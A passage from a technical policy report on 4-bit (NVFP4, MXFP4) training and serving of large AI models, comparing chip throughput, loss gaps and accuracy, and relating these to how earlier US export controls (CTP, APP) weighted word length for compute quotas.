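Finally, Nvidia rounds gradients at random. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2, and over many steps such errors can push the weights in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 2 four times out of five and into 3 otherwise, so the average is still 2.2. But individual errors get larger, and the small model diverged when Nvidia also rounded weights or activations this way.

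Nvidia tested each part of its method by taking the 12-billion-parameter model after 3.43 trillion tokens and continuing training with one part removed at a time. Every removal made the loss worse. Training remained stable with only the last four modules in BF16, so Nvidia could probably have run more of the model in 4 bits. Results from the small model did not always hold for the larger one. Randomly flipping signs in the Hadamard transform made no difference to the small model but improved the larger one.

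When Nvidia switched the model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the calculation of the model's outputs cut the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and moved about 6% of all computation to BF16.

### Newer recipes

Agrusa and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026. They trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens, and measured the gap against BF16 instead of FP8. Seven of the ten authors work at Nvidia.

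Their best recipe, Mosaic NVFP4, ended with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 on the dense model and less than 0.81% above it on the mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia's 2025 recipe did worse by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.06% in training loss.

Mosaic keeps the last 15% of the network in BF16 but changes the other three parts of the recipe. It drops two-dimensional scaling, although removing it had hurt the 12-billion-parameter model. Weights return to blocks of 16, and for the gradient calculation Mosaic rounds the already rounded weights a second time, which keeps the two versions of the weights close. It also transforms the inputs to both gradient products. In place of stochastic rounding, it uses MS-EDEN, which rotates the gradients at random and then corrects the scale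 of each block. This still keeps the average right, but with smaller individual errors. The biggest improvement came from MS-EDEN together with a better choice of block scales.

The layers in BF16 were harder to replace. With every linear layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, even with the rest of the Mosaic recipe. In *TetraJet-v2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did train models with all linear layers in NVFP4. They traced part of the problem to weights close to a rounding threshold, where tiny updates can flip the 4-bit value back and forth between, say, 0 and 0.5. Their software resets such weights to the middle of the rounding interval. But their largest model had 370 million parameters, and their longest run was 212 billion tokens, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model processed before it diverged.

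Short runs can also mislead about which recipe is best. In the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues, the ranking kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. This casts doubt on improvements tested only briefly. Dong and colleagues, for example, cut the gap to BF16 from 0.94% to 0.58% by correcting errors in channels with persistent outliers, but they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on only 60 billion tokens.

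### A blended rate for Rubin

If 15% of the work must stay at higher precision, a chip can't reach its NVFP4 rating in training, even in theory. Suppose that a Rubin chip runs at its full dense rating in each format and has 100 petaFLOP of linear-layer work to do. The 85 petaFLOP in NVFP4 take 85/35 = 2.4 seconds. The 15 petaFLOP in BF16 take 15/4 = 3.75 seconds, so the small BF16 share uses 61% of the time. The blended rate is:

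100 / (85/35 + 15/4) = about 16 PF

If the 15% of operations run in FP8, they take only 0.86 seconds and the blended rate rises to about 30 PF. The table gives the same calculation for the two Blackwell chips, in PF.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 | 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 85% NVFP4, 15% FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 16.2 | 30.4 |

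On Rubin, Nvidia's 4-bit recipe with BF16 layers is thus no faster on paper than running everything in FP8. This comparison slightly favors FP8, because Nvidia's FP8 baseline also kept three of its 62 modules in BF16, which would lower Rubin's FP8 rate to about 15 PF. Against that rate, the 4-bit recipe is still less than 10% faster. On a B200 it is over 40% faster, because the B200's BF16 units are closer in speed to its other units.

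Developers who train in NVFP4 on Rubin therefore have a strong reason to move the sensitive layers to FP8. Nvidia wrote in its 2025 report that either BF16 or MXFP8 should work for these layers. But Nvidia used BF16 in its long run, as did Agrusa and colleagues in their work, so the 30 PF figure still lacks a long test.

The choice between BF16 and FP8 layers affects how a quota should compare chips. At the blended rate, a Rubin counts as 2.6 B200s with BF16 layers and 3.9 with FP8 layers. The ratio of the two chips' FP8 ratings is also 3.9, as is the ratio of their NVFP4 ratings.

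These rates cover only linear layers and assume that the 15% of layers kept in BF16 perform 15% of the operations. In DeepSeek-V3, about 11% of all operations were not multiplications by the weights. If a model with the same proportions ran those operations in BF16 too, Rubin's blended rate would fall from 16 to about 12 PF. Delivered speeds would be lower still, as they were in Lambda's timed FP4 test.

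### The cost of a loss gap

A model with a slightly higher loss is slightly worse, and a developer could make up the difference by training a larger model or training for longer. The developer can estimate the extra computation needed by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that low precision has the same effect as removing some of a model's parameters. *QuEST* (2025) expresses this idea in a simple form:

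loss = A / (N × e)^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The factor e is the share of the parameters that effectively count at a given precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) gives a related law in which this share approaches 1 as the bit width grows, with each further bit increasing it by less.

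Low precision can also make the training data less useful. As Agrusa and colleagues explain, *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and others, 2025) distinguishes rounding errors in the calculation of a model's outputs, which act like a loss of parameters, from biased gradients, which act like a loss of training tokens.

The QuEST form can express the 8-billion-parameter model's 1.2% gap as extra computation. The constants used here come from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model: A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

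1. In BF16 (e = 1), 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens give a loss of 0.175 + 0.179 + 1.69 = 2.044.
2. A gap of 1.2% adds 0.025. If all of it comes from lost parameters, the first term rises to 0.199.
3. The first term has that value when N × e is 5.4 billion, so e is about 0.68.
4. To match the BF16 loss, the developer needs 8/0.68 = 11.8 billion parameters. On the same number of tokens, that is 47% more computation.

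Adding tokens instead would take 69% more computation with the same constants. A direct measurement by Nvidia suggests a lower figure. In its 2025 report, another 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss about 2.5% higher in MXFP4 than in BF16 and 1.5% higher in NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, closing a gap of 1.2 points takes about 45% more.

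These estimates are rough because the Chinchilla constants come from ordinary transformers trained on different data, and *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the law by Kumar and colleagues poorly fits training in low-bit floating-point formats.

If 47% is about right, making up for the loss gap cuts Rubin's blended rate from 30 PF to an effective 21 PF with the sensitive layers in FP8, and from 16 PF to 11 PF with those layers in BF16. Training entirely in FP8 would give 17.5 PF, with only a very small loss gap. So 4-bit training would be effectively about a fifth faster than FP8 training if the sensitive layers ran in FP8, but slower if they ran in BF16.

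Nvidia would object that a lower loss is useful only if the model does better at real tasks, and it has some evidence that a small gap makes no difference. Late in the pretraining of its model Nemotron 3 Super, the company tried switching from NVFP4 to MXFP8 for 1.6 trillion tokens. According to the paper *Nemotron 3 Super*, the loss improved but scores on practical tests did not, and Nvidia kept NVFP4 to the end. If loss gaps of this size don't matter, the 47% doesn't either. But benchmark scores vary by several percent between identical runs, so they could easily miss a small loss of ability.

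### Models pretrained in NVFP4

Nvidia has used its recipe to train two large open models, both mixture-of-experts hybrids of Mamba and transformer layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the larger one. The smallest model in the family, Nano, was still trained in BF16.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Pretraining tokens | Main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 billion | 3 billion | 25 trillion | BF16 |
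| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 billion | 13 billion | 25 trillion | NVFP4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 |

Training Ultra took about twice as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, assuming six operations per active parameter for each token. The 4-bit format has therefore worked in a larger training run than the one that established FP8.

Nvidia trained neither Super nor Ultra entirely in 4 bits. Besides the last 15% of the network, it kept Super's attention projections, embedding and several smaller parts in BF16. It also kept one type of Mamba layer in MXFP8, because too many of that layer's values rounded to zero in NVFP4. So more than 15% of the work was at higher precision, though Nvidia says that one of these exceptions hardly affected training time.

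Nvidia also noticed that more and more of Super's parameters had weight gradients of exactly zero, eventually 7% of them. To find the cause, it trained one copy of Nano in NVFP4 and another in BF16, each on 1 trillion tokens. The NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zero gradients, because very small gradients rounded to zero. When Nvidia switched a partly trained NVFP4 copy to BF16, the number returned to normal. The original Nano, trained in BF16, reached a similar number of zeros, but only after about 10 trillion tokens. So NVFP4 seems to speed up something that also happens at higher precision, and it is unclear how much harm this does.

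For Ultra, Nvidia reports a loss gap to BF16 of less than 0.4%. To measure it, Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and continued training for 74 billion tokens. It did not train a second Ultra in BF16 from the start. The short BF16 runs may understate the gap to such a model, and in the first two copies the gap was still slightly larger at the end than at the beginning. The result does fit a trend of smaller gaps in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) puts the gap at under 1% for Nano and under 0.6% for a larger mixture-of-experts model.

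A smaller gap may not take less computation to close, because a large model trained for a long time has less room to improve. The Chinchilla constants and Ultra's active parameter count imply that closing a 0.4% gap would take about 26% more computation.

Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, and Nvidia traced it to having switched the sum of the output layer's gradients from FP32 to BF16 to save time. BF16 has too few mantissa bits to register small contributions to the sum. Returning to FP32 solved the problem, so the 4-bit products had not caused it.

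The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Nvidia stopped it by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate early, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop the divergence, which suggests that 4-bit rounding was not the immediate cause. Earlier training in 4 bits could still have done damage, since signs of instability had appeared as early as 7.5 trillion tokens. Only a full BF16 run could have shown whether those signs would have appeared without 4-bit training.

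The finished base model outscored the base models of DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and two other open models on most knowledge tests. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, it scored 79, while the others scored 63 to 69. This shows that 4-bit training can produce a competitive model, but not that it does so without any loss of quality, because the training data differed too. Nvidia had added synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks. In a separate experiment, such data raised another Nemotron model's score on GPQA, a science test, from 31 to 42.

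### Adoption beyond Nvidia

Nearly all the evidence from large runs comes from Nvidia, which gains if customers believe they can use its chips' highest ratings. It chose the baselines and which results to publish. But it also reported the divergences and the zero gradients in detail, released the models and much of the training recipe, and relied on the format for its own most capable model.

Independent tests broadly agree with Nvidia's but are much smaller. Dong and colleagues, from universities and Alibaba, started from a gap of 0.94%, close to Nvidia's figures. Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Bosch, measured a 1.67-times speed-up over FP8 with all linear layers in 4 bits. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed its training schedule with its last four modules in BF16.

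The format of a published model is weak evidence of how its developer trained it. Nvidia trained Ultra's base model mostly in NVFP4 but released it in BF16. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it published NVFP4 versions made by converting the finished models. A developer's technical report is better evidence, but Epoch AI's survey found that many developers disclose too little about training.

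In June 2026, Nvidia said Ultra was, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training. Nvidia would probably hear of a larger run by one of its customers, but it might not be free to mention it, and Google can train on its own chips. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pretrain in 4 bits.

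## Serving gpt-oss and Kimi K2 in 4 bits

More developers run models with 4-bit weights than are known to have trained models in 4-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in 2025 with most of their weights in 4 bits, and larger open models followed in 2026. But a chip's FP4 rating applies when both inputs to each multiplication have 4 bits, and these models mostly multiply 4-bit weights by activations that have more bits.

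| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Expert weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | MXFP4 | BF16 or MXFP8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | INT4 | 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MXFP4 | FP8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 | MXFP8 |

All four are mixture-of-experts models, and their developers store only the experts' weights in 4 bits, but those weights make up most of each model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts hold 114.7 billion of the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, those parameters take up 61 GB. The rest of the model stays in BF16, according to vLLM, and adds about 4 GB. The total of about 65 GB matches the published file size and fits on one 80 GB chip, whereas the whole model in BF16 would need 234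 GB.

Nvidia's guide *GPT-OSS* lists BF16 activations for gpt-oss on Hopper chips and MXFP8 activations on Blackwell, "with similar accuracy". In *Run VLLM in Spark*, on Nvidia's developer forum, a user says the 8-bit option is faster but more likely to reduce accuracy.

Kimi K2 Thinking uses INT4, a format whose sixteen values are evenly spaced whole numbers. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes the method as weight-only quantization, meaning that the activations keep their original precision. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the file at 594 GB, compared with 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. That is an average of 4.75 bits per parameter instead of 8.

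Export controls may have influenced Moonshot's choice of INT4. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* says that Chinese developers target Hopper because they can't get Blackwell chips, and Hopper has no FP4 hardware. Baseten, which sells model hosting, converted the weights to NVFP4 to run them on B200s. The conversion can change some weights, because FP4 can't represent the INT4 values 5 and 7 exactly at a scale that fits the other values. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the company switched to MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations in its 2026 model for "broad hardware compatibility".

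### Quantization-aware training

The simplest way to make a 4-bit model is to round the weights after training. Moonshot and DeepSeek used quantization-aware training instead, which lets the model adapt to the rounding. OpenAI also post-trained gpt-oss with its expert weights already in MXFP4. As *Attn-QAT* (2026) explains, the method adds a rounding step to an otherwise normal training loop:

1. The software keeps a copy of each weight at full precision.
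2. It rounds the weight to 4 bits, expands it again and uses the result to compute the model's output.
3. It computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. The true gradient would nearly always be zero, because a small change in a weight rarely changes its rounded value.
4. It applies the update to the full-precision copy.

In the earlier NVFP4 example with a scale of 0.2, a weight of 0.98 rounded to 0.80. During quantization-aware training, the network computes its output with 0.80, so other weights can compensate. If training pushes the full-precision copy of the weight above 1.00, the rounded weight becomes 1.20.

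Moonshot applied this method to Kimi K2 Thinking during post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. For Kimi K3, Moonshot began using it at supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Neither stage requires chips with FP4 hardware, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss on H100s, which lack it.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a variant that reuses DeepSeek's FP8 training software. It rounds each expert weight to MXFP4 and then converts it to FP8 for the multiplication. The conversion loses no information, because FP8's E4M3 format can represent every FP4 value exactly and has two more exponent bits to cover differences between the block scales. DeepSeek checked that its weights stayed within the range where the conversion is exact.

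### Storage and arithmetic

An H100 can serve gpt-oss although it can't multiply 4-bit numbers. The software packs two FP4 values into each byte and unpacks them just before the multiplication (vLLM, 2025). The H100 then multiplies them by BF16 activations, so the arithmetic runs at the BF16 rate. The chip reads about a quarter as many bytes as it would with BF16 weights, but its peak speed doesn't change.

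Unpacking also takes work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on AMD's MI250, an older chip without FP4 matrix hardware. It lists unpacking and handling the scales among the main sources of overhead, along with small batches, sorting tokens by expert and synchronizing the layers. A quota that counted only FP4 operations would count the MI250 and the H100 as zero, although both can serve 4-bit models.

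Blackwell chips can multiply MXFP4 weights by MXFP8 activations directly, and vLLM's *gpt oss 120b* recommends this setup for the B200. This doesn't use the FP4 rating either, because according to DeepSeek, multiplying FP4 by FP8 has the same peak speed on existing hardware as multiplying FP8 by FP8. That would limit a B200 to 4.5 PF instead of 9 PF. DeepSeek adds that future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at multiplying FP4 by FP8. A quota therefore needs a rule for multiplications whose inputs differ in width, and counting them by the wider input matches current chips.

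Some models do use 4-bit activations. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* is a version of Kimi K3 for the MI350 and MI355 chips, with the experts' weights and activations in MXFP4 and attention in FP8. DeepSeek-V4 also multiplies FP4 by FP4 in one small component, which selects the earlier tokens that attention considers. According to *QUASAR* (2026), vLLM can run NVFP4 models natively on Blackwell. So the FP4 rating applies to some serving, but not to serving models in the formats that OpenAI and Moonshot chose for their own releases.

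### The roofline calculation

Even with 4-bit weights and activations, a chip reaches its FP4 rating only if it does enough arithmetic on each byte it reads from memory. Engineers estimate this with a roofline calculation:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Tom's Hardware gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s. At that bandwidth, the chip needs about 1,600 operations per byte to reach its dense NVFP4 rating of 35 PF, about 800 to reach its FP8 rating, and about 180 to reach its BF16 rating. With the 19.2 TB/s in Nvidia's specification table, the NVFP4 figure is about 1,800.

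Inference has two stages with very different numbers of operations per byte. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights.

In decode, each weight the chip reads is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. An NVFP4 weight and its share of the scale occupy 0.5625 bytes, so the chip performs only 2/0.5625 = 3.6 operations per byte when it serves a single user. This number rises when the chip generates tokens for many users at once, because it then uses each weight once per user. The table shows the attainable speed of an ordinary layer on Rubin, in PF, counting only the traffic from reading weights.

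| Tokens processed together | BF16 weights and arithmetic | 4-bit weights, BF16 arithmetic | 4-bit weights, FP8 arithmetic | 4-bit weights, FP4 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 1.4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

When processing one token at a time, Rubin runs at 0.2% of its FP4 rating. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of BF16 gives the 3.6-fold gain calculated earlier, but doing the arithmetic in 4 bits adds nothing. The FP4 rating becomes attainable at about 450 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the gain comes from doing the arithmetic in 4 bits, and storing the weights in 4 bits makes no difference.

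This probably explains the rough doubling of generation speed that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2 Thinking. Weight-only quantization doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but according to the model card, the gain applies to the low-latency mode, in which servers use small batches. If Moonshot compared the model with an 8-bit version, the smaller file alone would account for a speedup of about 1.7 times.

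Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches to reach the peak, because each expert sees only some of the tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, the router sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average. For each expert to receive 450 tokens, the server must process about 14,300 at once. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token and would need about 25,000.

Larger batches don't help with attention in the same way. For each conversation, the server keeps a cache of numbers computed from earlier tokens, and other users' tokens can't share it. In gpt-oss, groups of eight attention heads share the same cached keys and values, so the server uses each cached number in eight multiplications and eight additions per new token. If the cache is in BF16, that is 8 operations per byte, regardless of the number of users.

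### Decode and prefill in practice

Measured decode speeds for single users are far below the chips' ratings. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, reports about 113 tokens per second for one user of Kimi K3 in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). At two operations per active parameter for each token, that is 24 trillion operations per second, or about half a percent of the dense FP8 rating of a single GB300. The model is too large for one chip, so the share of the chips' combined rating is even smaller. LMSYS found that most of the delay came from starting hundreds of small programs for each token and from communication between chips. These delays reduce speed below the limit given by the roofline calculation.

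LMSYS then raised the speed to about 423 tokens per second with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. For a single user, the extra checks add almost no time because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. With many users, the checks compete with other requests for those units, so the software checks fewer predicted tokens.

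Prefill can come much closer to the peak. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each gpt-oss expert about 31 tokens on average, which limits Rubin to 7% of its FP4 rating. A prompt of 100,000 tokens gives each expert about 3,100, well above the threshold of 450. But reading the activations and writing 16-bit results adds memory traffic, which raises the threshold for gpt-oss's 2,880-by-2,880 matrices to about 1,500 tokens per expert, or a prompt of about 49,000 tokens.

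Prompts of that length are becoming common. At the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia said inputs had grown from 1,000–32,000 tokens to 100,000–400,000 as models took on longer tasks with tools, according to ServeTheHome. But much of a long prompt repeats text the server has already processed. Moonshot reports that in coding workloads, its service finds over 90% of input tokens in its cache. At that rate, a 100,000-token prompt leaves fewer than 10,000 tokens for prefill, so the server would have to combine several users' prompts to reach the FP4 peak.

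Large services often run prefill and decode on separate chips. LMSYS got its highest total throughput for Kimi K3 with equal numbers of chips on each. To give each user faster answers, it assigned up to four times as many chips to decode as to prefill. Decode therefore used between half and four fifths of the chips, and memory often matters more for decode than peak arithmetic does.

An FP4 rating overstates a new chip's value for serving these models. When both chips decode small batches with weights in the same format, Rubin's memory bandwidth lets it run 9 to 11 times as fast as an A100, although its headline rating is 80 times as high. The US export rule of January 2026 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and a quota could do the same.

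### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Moonshot calls the speed-up of Kimi K2 Thinking "lossless", but its model card gives no scores for a 16-bit version. OpenAI likewise ran all its gpt-oss evaluations in MXFP4, according to *gpt oss*. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 94.5%, with up to 96,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. These results show that models with 4-bit weights can reason well at length, but not how they would have scored with wider weights. Outside researchers can't easily find out, because although Moonshot explains how to unpack the weights to BF16, this doesn't restore the digits that rounding removed.

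Long reasoning could make rounding more harmful, because each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Moonshot says ordinary quantization often causes substantial losses in reasoning models for this reason, so it used quantization-aware training.

Independent tests of models rounded after training found little loss of accuracy at 8 bits but mixed results at 4 bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on competition mathematics, science and programming. The models kept their accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, and also with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Lower precision carried a significant risk of losing accuracy. *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (Mekala and colleagues, 2025) found an average loss of about 0.8% at 8 bits. But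 4-bit methods lost up to 59% on some tasks with long inputs, and the loss varied widely between models and methods.

Accuracy seems to suffer more when activations have 4 bits too. *KBBQ* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in NVFP4 and MXFP4. Its method, which transforms the numbers before rounding them, raised accuracy over plain rounding by between 0.5 points (Llama-3-8B in NVFP4) and 7.1 points (Qwen3-8B in MXFP4). Unless the models did better with this method than in BF16, plain rounding must have lowered accuracy by at least that much. The larger gain was in MXFP4, and *QATFactory* (2026) says that format's coarser scales can make quality harder to preserve. In Qin's tests, described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B also solved fewer mathematics problems in NVFP4 than in FP8.

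These were small models tested mostly on short tasks, and larger models may lose less. Still, the evidence for 8-bit inference is much stronger than the evidence for inference with 4-bit weights and activations, the only kind that can reach the FP4 rating.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training reasoning models, combines training with inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, known as rollouts, is ordinary inference and requires no gradients, so developers can run it at lower precision than the weight updates.

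Rollouts can take up most of a run's time. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), who developed the quantized-rollout method FlashRL, put the share at about 70% of training time for one 32-billion-parameter model. Rollouts probably account for a much smaller share of the operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so rollouts account for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token. For that quarter to take 70% of the time, the chips must do about a seventh as many operations per second during rollouts as during training, which is plausible because decode does so little arithmetic per byte.

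Narrower weights can therefore speed up reinforcement learning without changing the precision of the weight updates. If rollouts take 70% of the time, doubling their speed makes the whole run 1.54 times as fast, by the earlier formula for a training step.

LMSYS, for example, trained Kimi K3 on 64 GB300s, running a BF16 trainer alongside rollout software that used the model's MXFP4 weights. The trainer left those weights unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added BF16 weights, which it copied to the rollout software after each step. Over 12 hours, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The rollout software ran the experts with Marlin, a program that vLLM also uses to serve 4-bit weights on A100s. Since the A100 has no FP8 or FP4 hardware, these rollouts probably used 16-bit arithmetic too. In that case, the 4-bit weights reduced memory traffic, but the rollouts didn't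 use the GB300's rated FP4 throughput.

When rollouts use lower precision than training, the rounded model that writes the attempts behaves slightly differently from the one being trained, so the updates can push the weights in the wrong direction. FlashRL corrects for this by scaling each token's contribution to the update according to how likely the two versions were to write it. DeepSeek avoids most of the mismatch by training DeepSeek-V4 with weights already rounded to FP4, and uses the same 4-bit weights for rollouts and for its public service.

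Such runs would be hard to classify under a quota that counted training chips by their FP8 rating and inference chips by their FP4 rating. In LMSYS's example, the same 64 chips did both training and inference. If a developer split the two jobs between two data centres instead, the one generating rollouts would look much like an ordinary data centre serving customers.

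## How earlier computer export controls weighted word length

A quota that covers several number formats has to put them all on one scale. The present US export control measure does this by multiplying speed by bit width, which the regulations call "word length". Earlier US controls on computers used two other methods. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) gave narrow operations a somewhat lower weight than wide ones. Adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced CTP in 2006, ignores every operation narrower than 64 bits.

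### Composite theoretical performance

Until 1991, export officials rated computers by their processing data rate. In *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, Lawrence (1989) describes this rate as essentially the number of bits a machine processes per second. Officials calculated it for the shortest numbers the machine could handle, with a minimum of 16 bits for whole numbers and 30 for floating point. Lawrence objected that many scientific calculations depend more on longer numbers, and suggested using the highest rate over all lengths.

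CTP took the highest rate, but only after weighting each one by word length. The Commerce Department used it from August 1991 to April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the official notice of the change to APP, sets out the CTP method:

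1. For each arithmetic unit in the computer, the exporter finds the number of operations per second at every word length it supports.
2. The exporter multiplies each rate by a word-length factor.
3. The highest result is the unit's theoretical performance.
4. The exporter adds up the units, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount. Units that share memory count at 75%.

The word-length factor is:

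L = 1/3 + word length / 96

A 64-bit operation therefore has a weight of 1. The weight falls as numbers get shorter, but never below a third. A 4-bit operation gets three quarters of the weight of a 16-bit one, although it handles only a quarter as many bits.

Because of this floor, a chip gets a higher rating when it gives up word length for speed, for example by splitting 64 bits into several shorter numbers and working on all of them at once.

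| Word length | Weight | Operations at once | Weight × operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.667 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.417 | 8 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 16 | 6 |

The processor handles 64 bits at a time in every row, but its rating at 4 bits is six times its rating at 64 bits.

Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, raised a similar objection in *If you like pointless exercises* while CTP was still a proposal. He complained that a machine doing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the formula, the 16-bit machine would need only twice as many operations per second.

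CTP's rules also covered problems that arise with AI chips today. If the numbers in an operation differed in length, the exporter used the longest. Multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations would count as an 8-bit operation, and current chips do run it at 8-bit speed. Exporters also had to disregard unusually short times for operations on a number fixed in advance, such as multiplication by 0 or 1, and the same reasoning would exclude Nvidia's sparse ratings.

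### Why the government replaced it

In the 1990s, makers of ordinary processors added multimedia instructions that work on several short numbers at once. By 2006, cheap processors everywhere had them. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that counting these short operations overstated computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. After weighting for word length, four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation would double the rating.

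The overstatement mattered because officials wanted to control vector supercomputers, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers. These machines ran many scientific programs at a much higher share of their peak speed than clusters of ordinary processors did, and the government considered them more important to national security. CTP did not separate the two kinds well, and arguably rated vector machines too low relative to large groups of ordinary processors.

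CTP was also hard to calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives, some that simply counted processors and others that added memory or network bandwidth to the formula. The 2006 notice says all of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data. In 2004, the Defense and Energy departments reviewed the government's computing needs and benchmark results. The United States and Japan then proposed APP to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. The group adopted it in December 2005.

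### Adjusted peak performance

APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

A processor's rating is R, its peak 64-bit rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by a weight W, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The rating is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). A processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic is rated zero.

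The guide's examples include a server with four AMD Opteron processor cores and a single processor from the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer.

| | Opteron server | Cray X1E processor |
|---|---|---|
| Cores or processors | 4 | 1 |
| 64-bit operations per clock tick, each | 2 | 16 |
| Clock speed | 2.6 GHz | 1.13 GHz |
| Peak rate R | 0.0208 | 0.0181 |
| Weight W | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| APP | 0.0062 WT | 0.0163 WT |

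The Opteron server has the higher peak, but the Cray processor's rating is 2.6 times the server's. At the 2006 control limit of 0.75 WT, a Cray X1E with 47 processors needed an export licence for many destinations. A supercomputer built from Opterons on a specialised network reached the limit only at 481 cores.

The two weights are rough estimates of utilisation. The government based them on the share of peak speed that each kind of computer reached on benchmarks and on the programs officials cared about. A chip quota could do the same by multiplying the dense rating in each format by the share of it that chips typically reach in real training. In Lambda's test on the B200, for example, FP4 utilisation was about 58% of FP8 utilisation, so an FP4 operation would get about 58% of the weight of an FP8 one. The regulator would need more than one test to set such a weight.

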